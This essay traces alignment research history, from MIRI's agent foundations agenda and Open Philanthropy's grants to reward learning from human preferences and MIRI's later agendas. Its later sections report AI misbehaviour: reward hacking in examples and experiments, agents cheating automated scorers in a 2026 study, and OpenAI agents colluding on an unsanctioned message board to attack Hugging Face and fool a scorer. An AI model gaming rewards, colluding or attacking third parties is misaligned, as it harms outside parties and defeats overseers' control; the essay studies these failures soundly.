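The advisors compared all the work they had reviewed to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. They thought a supervised student would do much better. This was a harsh comparison for a research institute, but it covered only five results. Nate Soares, who had become MIRI's executive director, said the institute had published ten papers on its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. A fair estimate of its productivity would need to count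 the rest.

The advisors agreed most strongly that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Deep learning has since produced the most capable AI systems, so that scenario looks more likely now than it did in 2016. But this doesn't show that the advisors were right about how little MIRI's work would help in that scenario.

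The review was the first clear and detailed evidence against the programme from people who had studied it closely, so September 2016 is a reasonable date from which to ask whether MIRI persisted too long. However, the review assessed progress much more directly than relevance. A reviewer can check a proof and estimate how hard it was to find, but judging whether it will help align a future system requires predicting what that system will be like.

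### Why MIRI got the money anyway

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It decided against this mainly because of its doubts about agent foundations. Its staff thought they could make a case for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year. They settled on $500,000, about what they expected to give strong academic researchers in the field.

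One reason to fund MIRI was that the review could be wrong. MIRI had worked on AI risk for years when few others did, and it was hard to find anyone clearly qualified to judge its research. If the work was better than it looked, a grant could be very valuable because other funders were unlikely to support it.

Open Philanthropy also wanted the field to include different approaches. It thought MIRI was unusually pessimistic about making AI safe, and that some people should focus on how standard methods might fail. MIRI's research programme was also only three years old, and the planned work on machine learning might turn out better. The remaining reasons included MIRI's past influence and the time its senior staff had given to the review.

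In Kitcher's model, a field can need a funder willing to pay for the less promising method, and Open Philanthropy was acting as one. So by 2016 a major funder was treating what had been the field's main technical programme as a minority approach worth sustaining.

Open Philanthropy expected to renew the grant after a year, but planned a deeper reassessment after two. To keep funding MIRI beyond that, it would probably need to see either a stronger case for the theory's relevance, impressive work on machine learning, or some other new benefit.

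### MIRI's predictions and replies

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked MIRI how it thought they would turn out. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016) includes the predictions Soares sent him. These were his probabilities for the outside reviewers' opinions, along with what the reviewers decided.

| Paper | Bad | Middling | Good | Outside reviewers' opinion |
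|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | 25% | 65% | 10% | Very positive |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Unimpressed |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 35% | 57% | 8% | Mostly negative |

Soares correctly predicted that most reviewers would not be impressed, but he had given the paper that did best only a 10% chance of a good review. He had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone thought the result in "Asymptotic Convergence" was incorrect. When the reviewer found gaps in its proof, Soares agreed that it was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications.

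MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed even if it had made substantial progress, unless they had much more time to discuss the work. If so, an unfavourable review is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that reviewers would be unimpressed 80% of the time if the progress was real, and 95% of the time if it wasn't. Each unfavourable review would then multiply the odds of real progress by 0.80 / 0.95, or about 0.84. A starting estimate of 50% would fall to 46% after one such review, and to about 33% after four independent ones. So even reviewers who are hard to impress can provide useful evidence if there are enough of them and they don't all overlook the same things.

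In comments he sent before the reviews, Yudkowsky said that the ideas people would eventually use in a safe AI would probably be very simple, and that reviewers would think they could have come up with them. He took a difficult proof as a sign that MIRI was still confused about the subject. He could well be right about good basic theory, but unimportant results can look simple too, which makes good work hard for an outsider to recognise.

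Soares also thought the selection of papers had put MIRI at a disadvantage. He had counted "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence" as a single result, and agreed that neither was very compelling on its own. Each achieved one aim of reasoning about unproved mathematics, and MIRI was interested in how the obvious ways of achieving the two aims did not fit together. Open Philanthropy had the two papers reviewed separately. It also left out a paper about agents that learn to predict one another, to which Soares had given at least a 40% chance of a good outside review. He later described the choice of papers as an honest miscommunication, and wished he had explained his thinking more clearly from the start.

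When MIRI (2016) announced the grant, it told its supporters that the reviews were "generally negative" and linked to them. It also said that the two criticised papers had led directly to logical induction, which it published later that month. This was a good reply to the claim that MIRI had made little progress, because some of the work that looked trivial to reviewers had been a step towards something much better. But it didn't answer doubts about whether that progress would make AI safer.

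Soares denied that MIRI expected AI systems to reason by proving theorems, and thought advanced systems would almost certainly not be based on logic. MIRI used logic because it was the best tool available for describing claims about computations. Soares also thought rules of thumb would probably fail if the ideal method they approximated did not work. He agreed that research like the correction to Q-learning was worthwhile, but thought machine-learning researchers would do it without MIRI.

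Soares traced most of the disagreement over priorities to two questions. One was how hard it would be to align a system smarter than people without a principled understanding of how it reasoned. The other was whether basic research could change which kind of powerful AI people built first. MIRI was more pessimistic than the advisors about the first and more optimistic about the second. Its priorities depended on both views, because if people were going to build poorly understood systems whatever MIRI discovered, methods for making those systems safer would be more useful than a theory of how to build different ones. MIRI's optimism on the second question has not held up so far, since developers still build their most capable systems by training neural networks.

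### Dewey's case against highly reliable agent design

Open Philanthropy published little of its reasoning in 2016, but Dewey set out his own in 2017. As he understood it, MIRI's main argument was that people who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason will make many mistakes when designing an AI, and that even small mistakes could be catastrophic. He agreed that existing theories were unsatisfying and that some mistakes would be catastrophic, but he doubted whether highly reliable agent design would provide the understanding people needed.

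Dewey put the chance that the work would apply to advanced AI at about 25%. He couldn't find a case of anyone using a complete theory of this kind to predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. AIXI was the closest example. Two accomplished researchers told him that it inspired their work, but nobody seemed to have applied it to real systems. He also worried that any practical approximation of an ideal theory might lose the properties that made the theory attractive.

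The lack of support from other AI researchers lowered his estimate to about 20%. MIRI's unusual style might have put them off, but he doubted that this was the whole explanation, because some of them had taken up other topics from its agenda, such as correctable systems and learning what people value. He acknowledged that few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's work on philosophical decision theory either, even though he believed it was a very significant advance. In that case, he did blame poor communication and social barriers.

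Dewey thought it about 75% likely that other research was more promising than this work, especially training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He argued that a system would be unlikely to reach a very harmful decision if people would endorse each step of its reasoning. The system could also ask for help when a situation was unfamiliar or it was unsure what people would approve of. It would not need to copy human judgement perfectly, because even a rough understanding of people should be enough to know that they don't want to be killed or manipulated.

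Given this alternative, Dewey thought there was about a 10% chance that mature work on highly reliable agent design would significantly help researchers build aligned AI. That was enough for him to support some of the work, because few others would. He thought MIRI was about the right size to continue it and find out whether it was more valuable than it seemed, but he was ambivalent about funding MIRI's expansion.

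Soares thought Dewey had summarised MIRI's basic argument fairly well, but he didn't think an AI needed to be free of bugs or proved safe. He worried about early design choices that would be hard to reverse. For example, in the early 1970s the designers of the programming language C chose a way of marking the end of a piece of text that still causes security problems. He also thought AIXI had made little difference because it mostly combined ideas that AI researchers already used. He offered the work of Shannon and Turing, and the statistical ideas of Bayes, as better examples of useful theory.

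When Dewey asked which kinds of failure the research would prevent, Soares said that there was usually no simple link between one of MIRI's problems and a particular failure, but that a better understanding of reasoning should help with many failures at once. Basic science often works like this, but a funder has little to check until someone applies the theory.

Another participant in the discussion doubted the comparison with learning from people, an approach much of which Christiano had developed. The participant thought it might look more promising only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. This is a real danger when a community compares an old method with a new one, since people have had longer to find the old one's flaws. Christiano replied that his approach was concrete enough to criticise in detail, and that many of its problems would eventually arise for MIRI too.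 He saw this as a reason to work on those shared problems before decision theory or logical uncertainty.

Dewey expected some of his estimates to be wrong, and colleagues had disagreed with several of them before he published. The figures are best read as a careful opinion, but they make it easier to see where people disagreed. For example, someone who accepted the 25% estimate but had no confidence in learning from people could reasonably have wanted far more theory than Dewey did.

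### The later grants

One of MIRI's critics had bet $1,000 that Open Philanthropy's next review would not be more favourable, and lost. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, which was two and a half times the annual rate of the first grant and came sooner than planned.

Open Philanthropy now aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget, mainly because an outstanding machine-learning researcher with an interest in AI safety had reviewed MIRI's work on logical induction very positively. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was so excited about MIRI's research. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so it was less worried that a large grant would look like a special endorsement of MIRI.

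Most of its technical advisors' opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it had become more convinced that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". That is a good reason to fund an unusual project, but a much weaker claim than saying that agent foundations was the best use of the field's researchers. Open Philanthropy also changed its view in large part because one anonymous expert had praised the quality of the research, which was weaker evidence about whether the theory would ever apply to real systems.

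In February 2019 a committee at Open Philanthropy extended its support for MIRI by two years. The committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements, and an increase that November brought it to $2,652,500. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), the case for and against funding MIRI had not changed much. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $7,703,750 in 2020, bringing its general support since 2016 to about $14.6 million. It also gave $150,000 for a programme to retrain people for AI safety work.

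MIRI could spend the general grants as it chose, and from 2017 its main new work was on engineering-heavy projects. The growth in funding is therefore better evidence of Open Philanthropy's confidence in MIRI as an organisation than of its opinion of the 2014 agenda.

### Who deferred to whom?

The review suggests that alignment researchers did not defer to MIRI. People who knew the arguments well disagreed with MIRI in detail, and Open Philanthropy published most of their reviews of the completed papers. Open Philanthropy did give MIRI's confidence some weight, since Dewey thought it would be wrong to put only a 1% chance on MIRI's researchers being closer to the truth than he was. But he kept his own much lower estimate of the research's value. In 2016 there was no consensus in favour of agent foundations, at least among established researchers and the largest new funder.

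Smaller donors may have deferred to Open Philanthropy. MIRI's fundraisers brought in $597,000 in 2014 and $955,000 in 2015, but the 2016 fundraiser had raised about $384,000 with four days left. One critic suspected that the review had put donors off. Soares thought there could be several explanations, including that donors now expected Open Philanthropy to fund MIRI. In either case, a grant meant partly to preserve a minority approach could have reduced that approach's other support.

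Yudkowsky came to see Open Philanthropy's influence as a much larger problem. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, argues that before ChatGPT its grantmaking depended on the mistaken beliefs that human-level AI was probably at least 30 years away and that the chance of AI causing utter ruin was 10% or less. He is not impressed that people at Open Philanthropy could discuss other views, and asks whether anyone who held them could direct substantial amounts of money. The grants to MIRI partly answer him, since they show that Open Philanthropy would fund people who disagreed with it, but its own staff and committee still decided how much to give.

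A researcher who replied to Yudkowsky had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI while Open Philanthropy was funding it. Someone at Open Philanthropy had once refused to share their view on a question with the researcher, because they didn't want grant recipients to adapt their own views to it. The researcher agreed that some communities had deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy, but attributed this more to its reputation for good thinking than to its money. The researcher added that rationalists, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays, defer to him for similar reasons, and that both groups underestimate how much they defer.

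## The rise of alignment research on machine-learning systems

The alternative that Dewey preferred in 2017, teaching AI systems from human judgements, came mostly from researchers outside MIRI. Over about a year, starting in the summer of 2016, they published a paper listing safety problems to experiment on, then one describing a method for teaching a system goals that are hard to write down. Paul Christiano helped write both. He finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017 and went to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team, according to Filan (2021), who interviewed him.

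### Planning for AI built with known methods

In November 2016 Christiano argued that alignment researchers should focus mainly on "prosaic" AI, his term for a system that matches human abilities without requiring new ideas about how intelligence works. To make it superhuman, people would most likely use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more common. Engineers could already write code that might do this with enough computing power, but they had no idea how to write code that would make the system pursue what people want.

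Christiano gave the example of an AI that runs an organisation to maximise profit. While the AI is weak, its owners and the law can control it. A much more capable AI might manipulate governments or extort money, and nobody would know how to train it to serve the shareholders' interests instead of just increasing a number in the organisation's accounts.

Soares and Fallenstein had looked for problems that would arise under any design, because nobody knew which design would succeed. Christiano agreed that nobody knew, but thought researchers should study prosaic AI, the one design they could already describe. He put the chance of prosaic AI above 10%, and much higher if powerful AI came soon, when he thought early alignment research would matter most. Even if the eventual design was different, he expected it to share many techniques with prosaic AI.

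He also argued against waiting for more details. Suppose the right approach to alignment depends entirely on some unknown feature of the system's design, and the most likely possibility has probability *p*. Researchers who start working on that possibility today have a chance *p* of doing useful work, so knowing the answer first would make them at most 1/*p* times as productive. If *p* is 25%, waiting would make them at most four times as productive, and they would lose the years spent waiting.

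Christiano said the existing proposals were so undeveloped that researchers would need some good ideas before they knew what experiments to run. He disagreed with MIRI mainly about which systems to think about and how hard those systems would be to align.

Some people at MIRI thought that aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that nobody had a rigorous argument for this, and that it is very hard to show that no possible method will work. He thought the research was worthwhile either way, because showing that alignment was infeasible would give developers a strong reason to coordinate or to build AI differently. But this leaves out the possibility that researchers find methods that work well enough for companies to sell their systems, without learning whether those methods will work on much more capable ones.

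Christiano also had a less demanding idea of success. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he thought MIRI wanted a guarantee that nobody would ever create an unaligned intelligence. He himself wanted only to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as the people who built them. Someone with his standard could accept methods that MIRI would consider too incomplete.

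### Five problems to experiment on

A few months before Christiano made this argument, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had proposed research on learning systems that did not depend on any forecast about superhuman AI. They studied "accidents", meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. They thought that talking about extreme scenarios was unnecessary and could make the discussion too speculative. Their list has five problems, which they illustrate with a robot that cleans offices:

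- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Reward hacking: the robot gets its reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its cameras.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask people about every object.
- Safe exploration: the robot should try out ways of mopping, but should never put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
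- Distributional shift: the robot learned its habits in an office, and some of them are dangerous in a factory.

In the first two cases, the designers have given the robot the wrong objective. In the third, they have a way to judge its behaviour, but using it often is impractical. In the last two, the objective is right, but the robot causes harm while learning or because it has learned too little.

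Side effects show how hard these problems are. Nobody can list every kind of damage in advance and penalise each one. If the designers instead penalised any difference between the room now and the room at the start, the robot would try to stop other people from changing anything. The designers could compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but a robot carrying a heavy box can't safely stop.

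Another idea is to penalise the robot for having influence, using a standard measure of how precisely it can control its surroundings. By this measure, being able to cut off power to a million houses with a button counts as very little influence, because the robot can only press the button or leave it alone. The penalty might also lead the robot to break a vase immediately, to remove the option of breaking it later.

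In 2016, MIRI compared its agenda with that of "Concrete Problems". MIRI had begun with the least understood long-term problems, because these were likely to need the most work. "Concrete Problems" began with the long-term problems that applied most directly to existing systems, because these were the easiest to connect with other AI research. The agendas shared some problems. MIRI had already been interested in limiting a system's impact, and it saw work on realistic world-models as one way to prevent reward hacking. But MIRI's comparison lists no counterpart in "Concrete Problems" for decision theory, logical uncertainty or Vingean reflection. A newcomer who started from the 2016 list would learn about many of the dangers that worried MIRI, but much less of the theory that MIRI had spent most of its time on.

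### Teaching a system by comparing video clips

It is hard to write a formula that rewards a robot for scrambling an egg well, but people can recognise well-scrambled eggs. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this kind of recognition to train systems in simulated robot tasks and Atari video games. The work was a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind. Their method has three parts, which run at the same time:

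1. An agent acts in the game or simulation. A separate neural network, the reward predictor, scores what it does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common.
2. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better.
3. Training adjusts the reward predictor to fit the person's choices.

The predictor gives each moment of a clip a reward. If the rewards in the two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the method assumes that the person will prefer the first with probability

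e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

If the predicted rewards total 3 for the first clip and 2 for the second, the predicted probability that a person chooses the first is about 0.73. If the person chooses the second, training raises that clip's predicted reward relative to the first's. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the probability in this example to about 0.71. They usually trained three predictors and asked people about the clips the predictors disagreed about most.

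In the main tests, the agent never saw the real score and had to work out its task from people's choices. Most of these people were contractors who got a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They typically spent three to five seconds on each comparison, and each experiment needed 30 minutes to five hours of their time.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Often close to training on the real reward |
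| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most games, with mixed success in matching ordinary training |
| Robot backflips | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Success in under an hour of human time |
| Driving alongside other cars | about 1,300 | Success for much of the time, with confusion when the background changed |

The last three tasks had no existing reward to copy. Their results are the most interesting because the method is meant for such tasks, but Christiano and colleagues gave the feedback themselves. Each human-feedback result on the robot tasks and Atari games comes from a single run. In Q*bert, the agent trained with human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

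The experiment also produced a case of reward hacking. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the predictor learned only part of what mattered. As a result, in the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on indefinitely. Collecting new comparisons throughout training let people correct such mistakes.

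Anyone can tell whether a simulated robot has done a backflip, but people would find it much harder to compare two business strategies or two long computer programs. A system might learn to produce work that only looks good. The experiment was therefore a step towards giving AI systems complicated goals, but it left open how to supervise a system whose actions its supervisors can't judge, which is an important part of aligning AI that is smarter than people.

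### Whether this work was possible before 2015

The basic idea was older. Christiano and colleagues cite work from 2009 in which people trained a system by rating its behaviour, and several studies from 2011 and 2012 that used ratings or comparisons. Akrour and two co-authors used essentially the same approach in 2012, but their tasks were much simpler, and they could assume that the reward was a simple combination of features a programmer had chosen. The formula for predicting people's choices dates from 1952.

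Researchers lacked the means to apply the idea to complicated behaviour. The robot simulator that Christiano and colleagues used dates from 2012, and the first paper on deep learning for the same seven Atari games they used appeared in 2013. Their two training algorithms came out in 2015 and 2016. A small group could have run a simple version of the experiment in 2013, but not the version that persuaded people the method would scale.

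A simple version may not have taught anyone much about alignment. Amodei and colleagues suggest that side effects and reward hacking had received little study because they become serious only in complex environments and with fairly sophisticated agents. An experimenter in 2013 might therefore have found few failures to study, which is a good defence of MIRI's decision not to build an experimental programme then.

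Before 2015, the field had not yet had the chance to run large-scale experiments on learned systems. That is a weaker defence of leaving those systems out of its theory, which was its main omission. The puzzles about side effects in "Concrete Problems" need only careful thought, and someone could have worked through them in 2013. Christiano argued that even in 1990, a person asked for a concrete way to build human-level AI could easily have assigned a 10–20% probability to the possibilities he called prosaic. He made this estimate in 2016, when deep learning had already had great successes, so hindsight may have influenced it. But Muehlhauser and Amodei were discussing similar possibilities at the October 2013 meeting.

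### Why the approach grew

Once experiments were possible, they had practical advantages. An Atari run took about a day and cost about $25 for computing and about $36 for human feedback at the US minimum wage. Researchers could learn within a week whether an idea worked, and could publish the result in the usual venues without first persuading colleagues that superintelligence was a danger. New funding and company laboratories in 2015 and 2016 gave these researchers somewhere to work.

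Companies also had commercial reasons to want systems that do what users ask. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that the developers of the chatbot Llama 2-Chat had collected over 1.4 million human comparisons by 2023. That is about 250 times as many as Christiano and colleagues used for an Atari game.

People had good arguments for studying learned systems, and the 2017 experiment was evidence that one approach worked. But the work would probably have grown without either, because it was useful for making products. Its growth also didn't depend on anyone finding that agent foundations had failed. Both points make it harder to call the shift a healthy correction.

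### MIRI's objection that this work misses the hard part

By 2022 most alignment researchers were studying learned systems, and MIRI's leaders thought that most of them were avoiding the central difficulty. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares writes that the hardest problems are more technical than moral. He thinks making a very capable AI aim at anything in particular is harder than deciding what it should aim at, and that almost nobody was working on the harder problem.

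Soares went on to criticise a range of current proposals for neglecting what he calls the "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI system's abilities start to generalise very widely but its alignment doesn't. A common analogy is with human evolution. Natural selection gave people a sex drive, which for a long time led them to have children. Then people became clever enough to invent contraception. Their desires hadn't changed, but no longer produced the result that evolution had selected for.

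The same could happen to an AI system trained to behave well. Like the AI in Yudkowsky's 2013 example that wants people to smile, it might behave well in tests but have a goal that leads it to act very differently once it has more options.

Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that researchers would have to succeed on their first attempt with a system capable of killing everyone, because they would not survive a failure. He had earlier objected to Christiano's plan to build capable systems out of many weaker ones. He expected that a system trained to do something would mostly do it but deviate in odd ways, and that combining many such systems could make these deviations worse.

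Christiano agreed that people might get only one chance with the first really dangerous system, but he argued that researchers could still learn beforehand by producing small-scale versions of alignment failures and testing remedies, as they do in other fields. He also agreed that many alignment projects did little about the key difficulties and that people tended to choose whatever was easiest to make progress on.

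The dispute therefore depends on how much the failures of weaker systems resemble those of stronger ones, and on how suddenly the dangerous abilities arrive. Soares's position is hard to test, since a method that works on every existing system might still fail at the sharp left turn. He could still be right, but he needs independent reasons to expect such a break. The evolutionary analogy gives only modest support, because engineers can inspect and retrain an AI system as it develops, whereas evolution could not examine what people wanted.

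Even if Soares was right, the field shouldn't necessarily have stayed with the 2014 agenda, because a theory of logical uncertainty doesn't explain how to give a neural network a particular goal. His objection is better evidence that the larger field also risked premature consensus, with researchers concentrating on failures they could measure.

### Automated researchers in 2026

A study from August 2026 is some of the best evidence that alignment research on learned systems can make steady progress. Chen and colleagues, working in an Anthropic fellowship programme, asked AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to act as alignment researchers. The agents tried to correct ten failures in small open models, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed and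 tested training methods, and shared the results.

Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much it closed the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one. A method that raised a model's score from 40% to 70%, for example, closed half the gap. The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety. On each of the seven failures these ideas covered, the agents' best method did better. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because only the agents could test and improve their ideas. Their figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some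 luck.

In a further test, the agents used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The early version had already had some alignment training, but the test is still closer to the situation that matters, in which people use one AI system to align a stronger one.

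Agent foundations never gave researchers this kind of frequent, measurable feedback. But the study covers only failures that people already know how to measure, and Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives reasons to expect problems with such research. Automated researchers face pressure to produce work that passes review, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be those reviewers are least likely to notice. Different agents may also make the same mistakes because they share training data and methods.

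In the August study, Chen and colleagues already caught the agent cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent retested the same method to try to get a higher score by luck, and none of the methods they reported involved cheating. The results are therefore good evidence against the view that this research can't improve a model's behaviour, but little evidence about whether improvements would survive a sharp left turn.

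### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious evidence on the other side comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking abilities with some safeguards switched off. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a safety organisation.

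The agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realised the attack was outside their task and unethical. Many had been given tasks that were probably impossible. In its technical report, OpenAI says that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, which made them more likely to cheat again.

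This was reward hacking, one of the five problems in "Concrete Problems". Amodei and colleagues had correctly identified a danger that would still matter ten years later, in far more capable systems. But OpenAI had studied reward hacking for much of that time and still trained a model that attacked another company to get a better score. Researchers can describe a problem, measure it and reduce it in many cases without having solved it.

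The incident supports part of Soares's argument, since the agents behaved much worse in unusual circumstances that their training had not prepared them for. It looks less like a sharp left turn, in which good behaviour suddenly breaks down as a system becomes more capable, because training had already rewarded similar conduct and an OpenAI team had noticed some of the warning signs in late May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some agents refused to take part. It also reports that the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products could make such attacks more than 100 times less likely, and that its existing monitoring system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. OpenAI ran these tests afterwards, when it knew what to look for, so they may overstate how well the safeguards would have worked at the time.

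Investigators could explain much of what happened by studying the agents' training and written reasoning. This favours research on learned systems over theory about ideal agents, although it doesn't show that this research will be enough. Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky depends on there being failures people can survive and learn from. In a post for Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last one people get.

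## MIRI's own attempts to change its research, 2016 to 2020

MIRI twice tried to move much of its research away from agent foundations, even though it seemed the most likely to be locked in, because it had written the agenda, hired people to work on it and defended it against Open Philanthropy's reviewers. In 2016 it assigned about half of its research time to problems with machine-learning systems, and in 2017 it began a larger programme that relied on software engineers, but it was disappointed by both attempts.

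### The machine-learning agenda

Around March 2016, MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor came to think that AI safety researchers should spend more time on machine learning. Some other researchers had begun to expect powerful AI sooner. After discussions with Yudkowsky, Soares, Christiano and others, she drew up a list of problems, which Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) published that summer as *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. In the slides for an August talk, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2016), they listed two assumptions that the 2014 agenda had not made: that future AI might be much like existing machine-learning systems, and that it might come soon.

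The new agenda had eight areas:

- Inductive ambiguity identification: how can a system notice that its training examples don't settle a new case?
- Robust human imitation: how can a system learn to copy a person doing something difficult?
- Informed oversight: how can a system help its supervisor judge what it has done?
- Generalizable environmental goals: how can a system pursue a goal about the world itself, and not just about what its sensors show?
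- Conservative concepts: how can a system learn a concept that leaves out strange borderline cases, so that a cooking robot with an empty fridge doesn't count the cat as food?
- Impact measures: how can a system reach its goal with few side effects?
- Mild optimization: how can a system stop once it has done a job well enough?
- Averting instrumental incentives: how can designers avoid giving a system reasons to deceive its operators or compete with them for resources?

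These areas expanded on the parts of the 2014 agenda about error tolerance and value specification. They did not include decision theory, logical uncertainty or Vingean reflection, which had taken most of MIRI's time.

### Noticing an ambiguous case

Taylor and colleagues illustrated the first area with an old story about the US Army, which supposedly trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did very well, but someone then noticed that all the Soviet tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day, so it had learned to recognise the weather. They call this a parable, but Dietterich told them of a similar case in his own laboratory. His team had made microscope slides of different kinds of bugs on different days, and their program learned to identify the bugs by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

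A safer system would realise that it had never seen a Soviet tank on a cloudy day, and ask for help. One existing method, active learning, does this by keeping every rule that fits the examples:

1. "Sunny means Soviet" and "this shape means Soviet" both give the right answer for every training picture.
2. The system looks for a picture on which the rules disagree, such as an American tank on a sunny day.
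3. It asks a person what the picture shows, and drops the rule that got it wrong.

This works well with two rules, but a capable system would have to consider far more. Suppose pictures differ in ten yes-or-no features, which makes 1,024 possible kinds of picture, and the training examples cover only two of them. If the system treats every possible rule as plausible, it can't use an answer about one kind of picture to learn about the others, so it has to ask about all 1,022 that remain. The hard part of the problem is finding a good way to decide which rules are plausible, so that the system can ask fewer questions.

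Other methods had different weaknesses. A Bayesian system could be unsure how much the light matters, but only if its model included a variable for light. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one about 95% of the time, but Taylor and colleagues wanted a system that would eventually make no significant mistakes. Most existing guarantees also required new cases to resemble the training examples, but the Soviets might respond to the system by disguising their tanks.

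### Why the agenda stalled

In its August 2016 strategy update, MIRI (2016) named five researchers who would work on the new machine-learning agenda and predicted modest progress. The following spring, MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) compared its predictions with its own estimates of its progress, on a scale from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress). MIRI counted most work on this agenda under error tolerance or value specification.

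| Area | Predicted for 2016 | Achieved in 2016 | Predicted for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty, and learning about a world that contains the learner | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Error tolerance | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Value specification | 3 | 2 | 1 |

MIRI was scoring its own work, and each score reflects only the largest result in that area. But by these scores, the new agenda was doing badly while parts of the old one were doing better than expected. MIRI therefore had a reason besides habit to return to theory in 2017. The scores measure technical progress, though, not how much that progress would help make AI safe.

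Taylor stopped working on the agenda within about a year. In *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (Taylor, 2017), she wrote that her work on inductive ambiguity now looked like a dead end, although she wasn't highly confident of that. She and her colleagues understood many of the other problems only slightly better than before, and still vaguely.

Taylor thought the main reason was that the problems were very hard. The team had chosen them because they were important and seemed plausibly solvable. Researchers had started the more successful agent foundations problems with a strong intuition that a solution existed. The new problems also lacked a clear mathematical standard for success. For instance, it was not obvious that anyone could state the problem of environmental goals in mathematics. This made them a poor fit for Taylor, who strongly preferred theory to experiment.

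Taylor also admitted that, although she was officially the agenda's lead, she had mostly worked on other things, including logical induction. She thought this was mostly the right choice but said it had made "the official story somewhat misleading". MIRI may therefore have spent well under half of its research time on the agenda.

So the agenda was a weak test of research on learned systems. A few theorists worked on it part-time for about a year and learned mainly that their usual methods made little progress on the problems. During the same period, Christiano and colleagues' experiment with video clips produced results without first needing a mathematical definition of success, though it did not provide the strong guarantees MIRI wanted.

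### The engineering research that began in 2017

By April 2017, MIRI's researchers on average thought human-level AI was moderately more likely to be built before 2035 than they had thought a year or two earlier. MIRI pointed to growing investment in AI and to AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that had beaten the best human Go players without any large conceptual breakthrough. It also concluded that powerful AI was more likely to share features with the machine learning of the time. Yet in its next large project, MIRI tried to find a replacement for the way machine learning systems learn.

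Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to a network's internal numbers to improve its performance. They don't choose how the network will reason, and often can't tell afterwards how it reasons. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) wrote that MIRI was seeking "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" that would be as widely applicable as gradient descent but much easier to understand and align. MIRI also wanted to find parts of thinking that people could make fully transparent without returning to old-fashioned symbolic AI, and to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet set up on a computer.

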